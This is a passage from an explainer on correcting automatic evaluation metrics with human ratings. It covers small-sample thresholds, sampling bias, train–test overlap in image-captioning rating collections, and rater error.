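In most of the datasets, having people rate both systems on the same sentences reduced the number of ratings needed by more than the best metric did. When people rated different sentences for each system, the variance of the human-only comparison was 16% to 181% higher, depending on the dataset.

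### When there are very few ratings

Evaluators don't know the best weight in advance and usually estimate it from the same human ratings. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, show that errors in this estimate can make the corrected score less precise than the plain human average. If the scores are normally distributed and there are plenty of unrated outputs, the correction helps only when the correlation is greater than:

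1/√(n − 2)

The correction helps only if the metric's correlation with human ratings is above 0.24 for 20 ratings, or 0.07 for 200. With a metric as weak as BLEU was for English-to-German translation, people would have to rate about 80 sentences before the correction helped.

Using the same ratings to choose the weight and calculate the confidence interval also tends to make the interval too narrow. Mani and colleagues recommend splitting the ratings in half, using each half to choose the weight for the other, and averaging the two estimates. This raises the threshold for 20 ratings to 0.35. Gao and colleagues simulated comparisons between two equally good systems. With 20 rated sentences, a standard test produced a false difference up to 12% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. A permutation test stayed close to 5%.

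### A random sample from the same system

The correction assumes that the judge's average error is the same on the rated and unrated outputs, which random sampling ensures, apart from chance differences. Suppose half of the 5,000 answers are short, and the judge scores short answers 0.10 too low and long ones 0.22 too low. The right correction is 0.16. If people rate only short answers because those take less time, the corrected score will be 0.85 instead of 0.91, and the confidence interval will not account for this error.

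Each new system also needs its own ratings, because a judge's error can depend on the system. For example, GenEval's score for Stable Diffusion 2.1 was slightly too high, while its score for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image was far too low. Using the Stable Diffusion error to correct the Gemini score would have lowered it further.

The reduction in human ratings needed can also change from one set of systems to another. Chaganty and colleagues found that word-overlap metrics correlated better with human ratings for systems that copied more of their answers from the source text. A correlation measured on last year's systems is therefore only a rough guide to how many ratings the next evaluation will need.

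### Old ratings can flatter a trained metric

Angelopoulos and colleagues also assume that the judge is independent of the human ratings used to correct it. Training a metric on those ratings breaks this assumption. In an extreme case, the judge in the worked example might memorise all 200 ratings without improving on other answers. Its average on the sample would then match the human average of 0.90, so the measured error would be zero and the "corrected" score would stay at 0.75.

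This kind of overlap can happen by accident when researchers reuse old ratings. In *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) audited three collections of human ratings of image captions: Polaris, Nebula and Spica. Each has a training set and a test set, and each came with a new trained metric. Zhang and colleagues searched for test items whose image and caption also appeared in another collection's training set. Spica's training set contained 68.4% of the ratings in the Polaris test set, and Nebula's contained 50.2%. The copies nearly always had the same human scores, so training a metric on either set gave it many of the answers to the Polaris test.

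To measure the effect, the researchers retrained Pearl, the metric released with Spica, without the duplicates. Its Kendall's τ on the Polaris test, multiplied by 100, fell from 61.3 to 57.6. Removing data can weaken a metric for other reasons, so they also compared different parts of the test. Training with the duplicates raised Pearl's result by 6.4 points on the duplicated items but only 1.2 points on images that were not in its training data. The advantage on duplicated items also grew with every pass through the training data, from 2.5 to 10.4 points, which is strong evidence that Pearl had memorised them.

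DENEB, the metric released with Nebula, gained less than one point from its duplicates. Spica lists a caption once for every rating, 6.4 times on average, while Nebula lists it once with the average score, so Pearl had many more chances to memorise each duplicated caption. The overlap alone therefore doesn't show how much a metric's result is inflated.

Each paper tested its own metric on data that had almost no overlap with the metric's training data, so Zhang and colleagues don't claim that the published results for these metrics are wrong. The problem arises when a metric trained on one collection is tested on another. For example, several papers report results on the Nebula test for Polos, the metric released with Polaris, although Polos's training set contains 24.4% of that test. Zhang and colleagues recommend ranking a trained metric only after removing every test item from its training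 data.

Even without duplicates, a high correlation on old ratings may not carry over to new systems. About a quarter of the ratings in the Polaris test are the lowest possible score, mostly for captions that obviously don't match the image. About 70% of the best metric's τ comes from spotting these captions. If a new captioning system rarely makes such mistakes, the metric will correlate less with human ratings of that system's captions and save fewer human ratings.

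### Errors in the human ratings

The corrected score estimates how the raters would have scored all the outputs, so it includes any bias they share, no matter how many outputs they rate. Independent mistakes by individual raters do less harm because they only widen the interval.

The interval can also leave out differences between raters. If one strict person rates all 200 answers, the formula treats that person's standard as the truth. Dividing the answers among several raters, with some answers rated by more than one person, would at least show how much their standards vary.

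Evaluators can also check a few of the human ratings. In the 2018 study, raters accepted only 73.5% of the reference answers, which were supposed to be correct. Chaganty and colleagues looked at 30 of the rejected answers and found that the raters had been right to reject about 95% of them.
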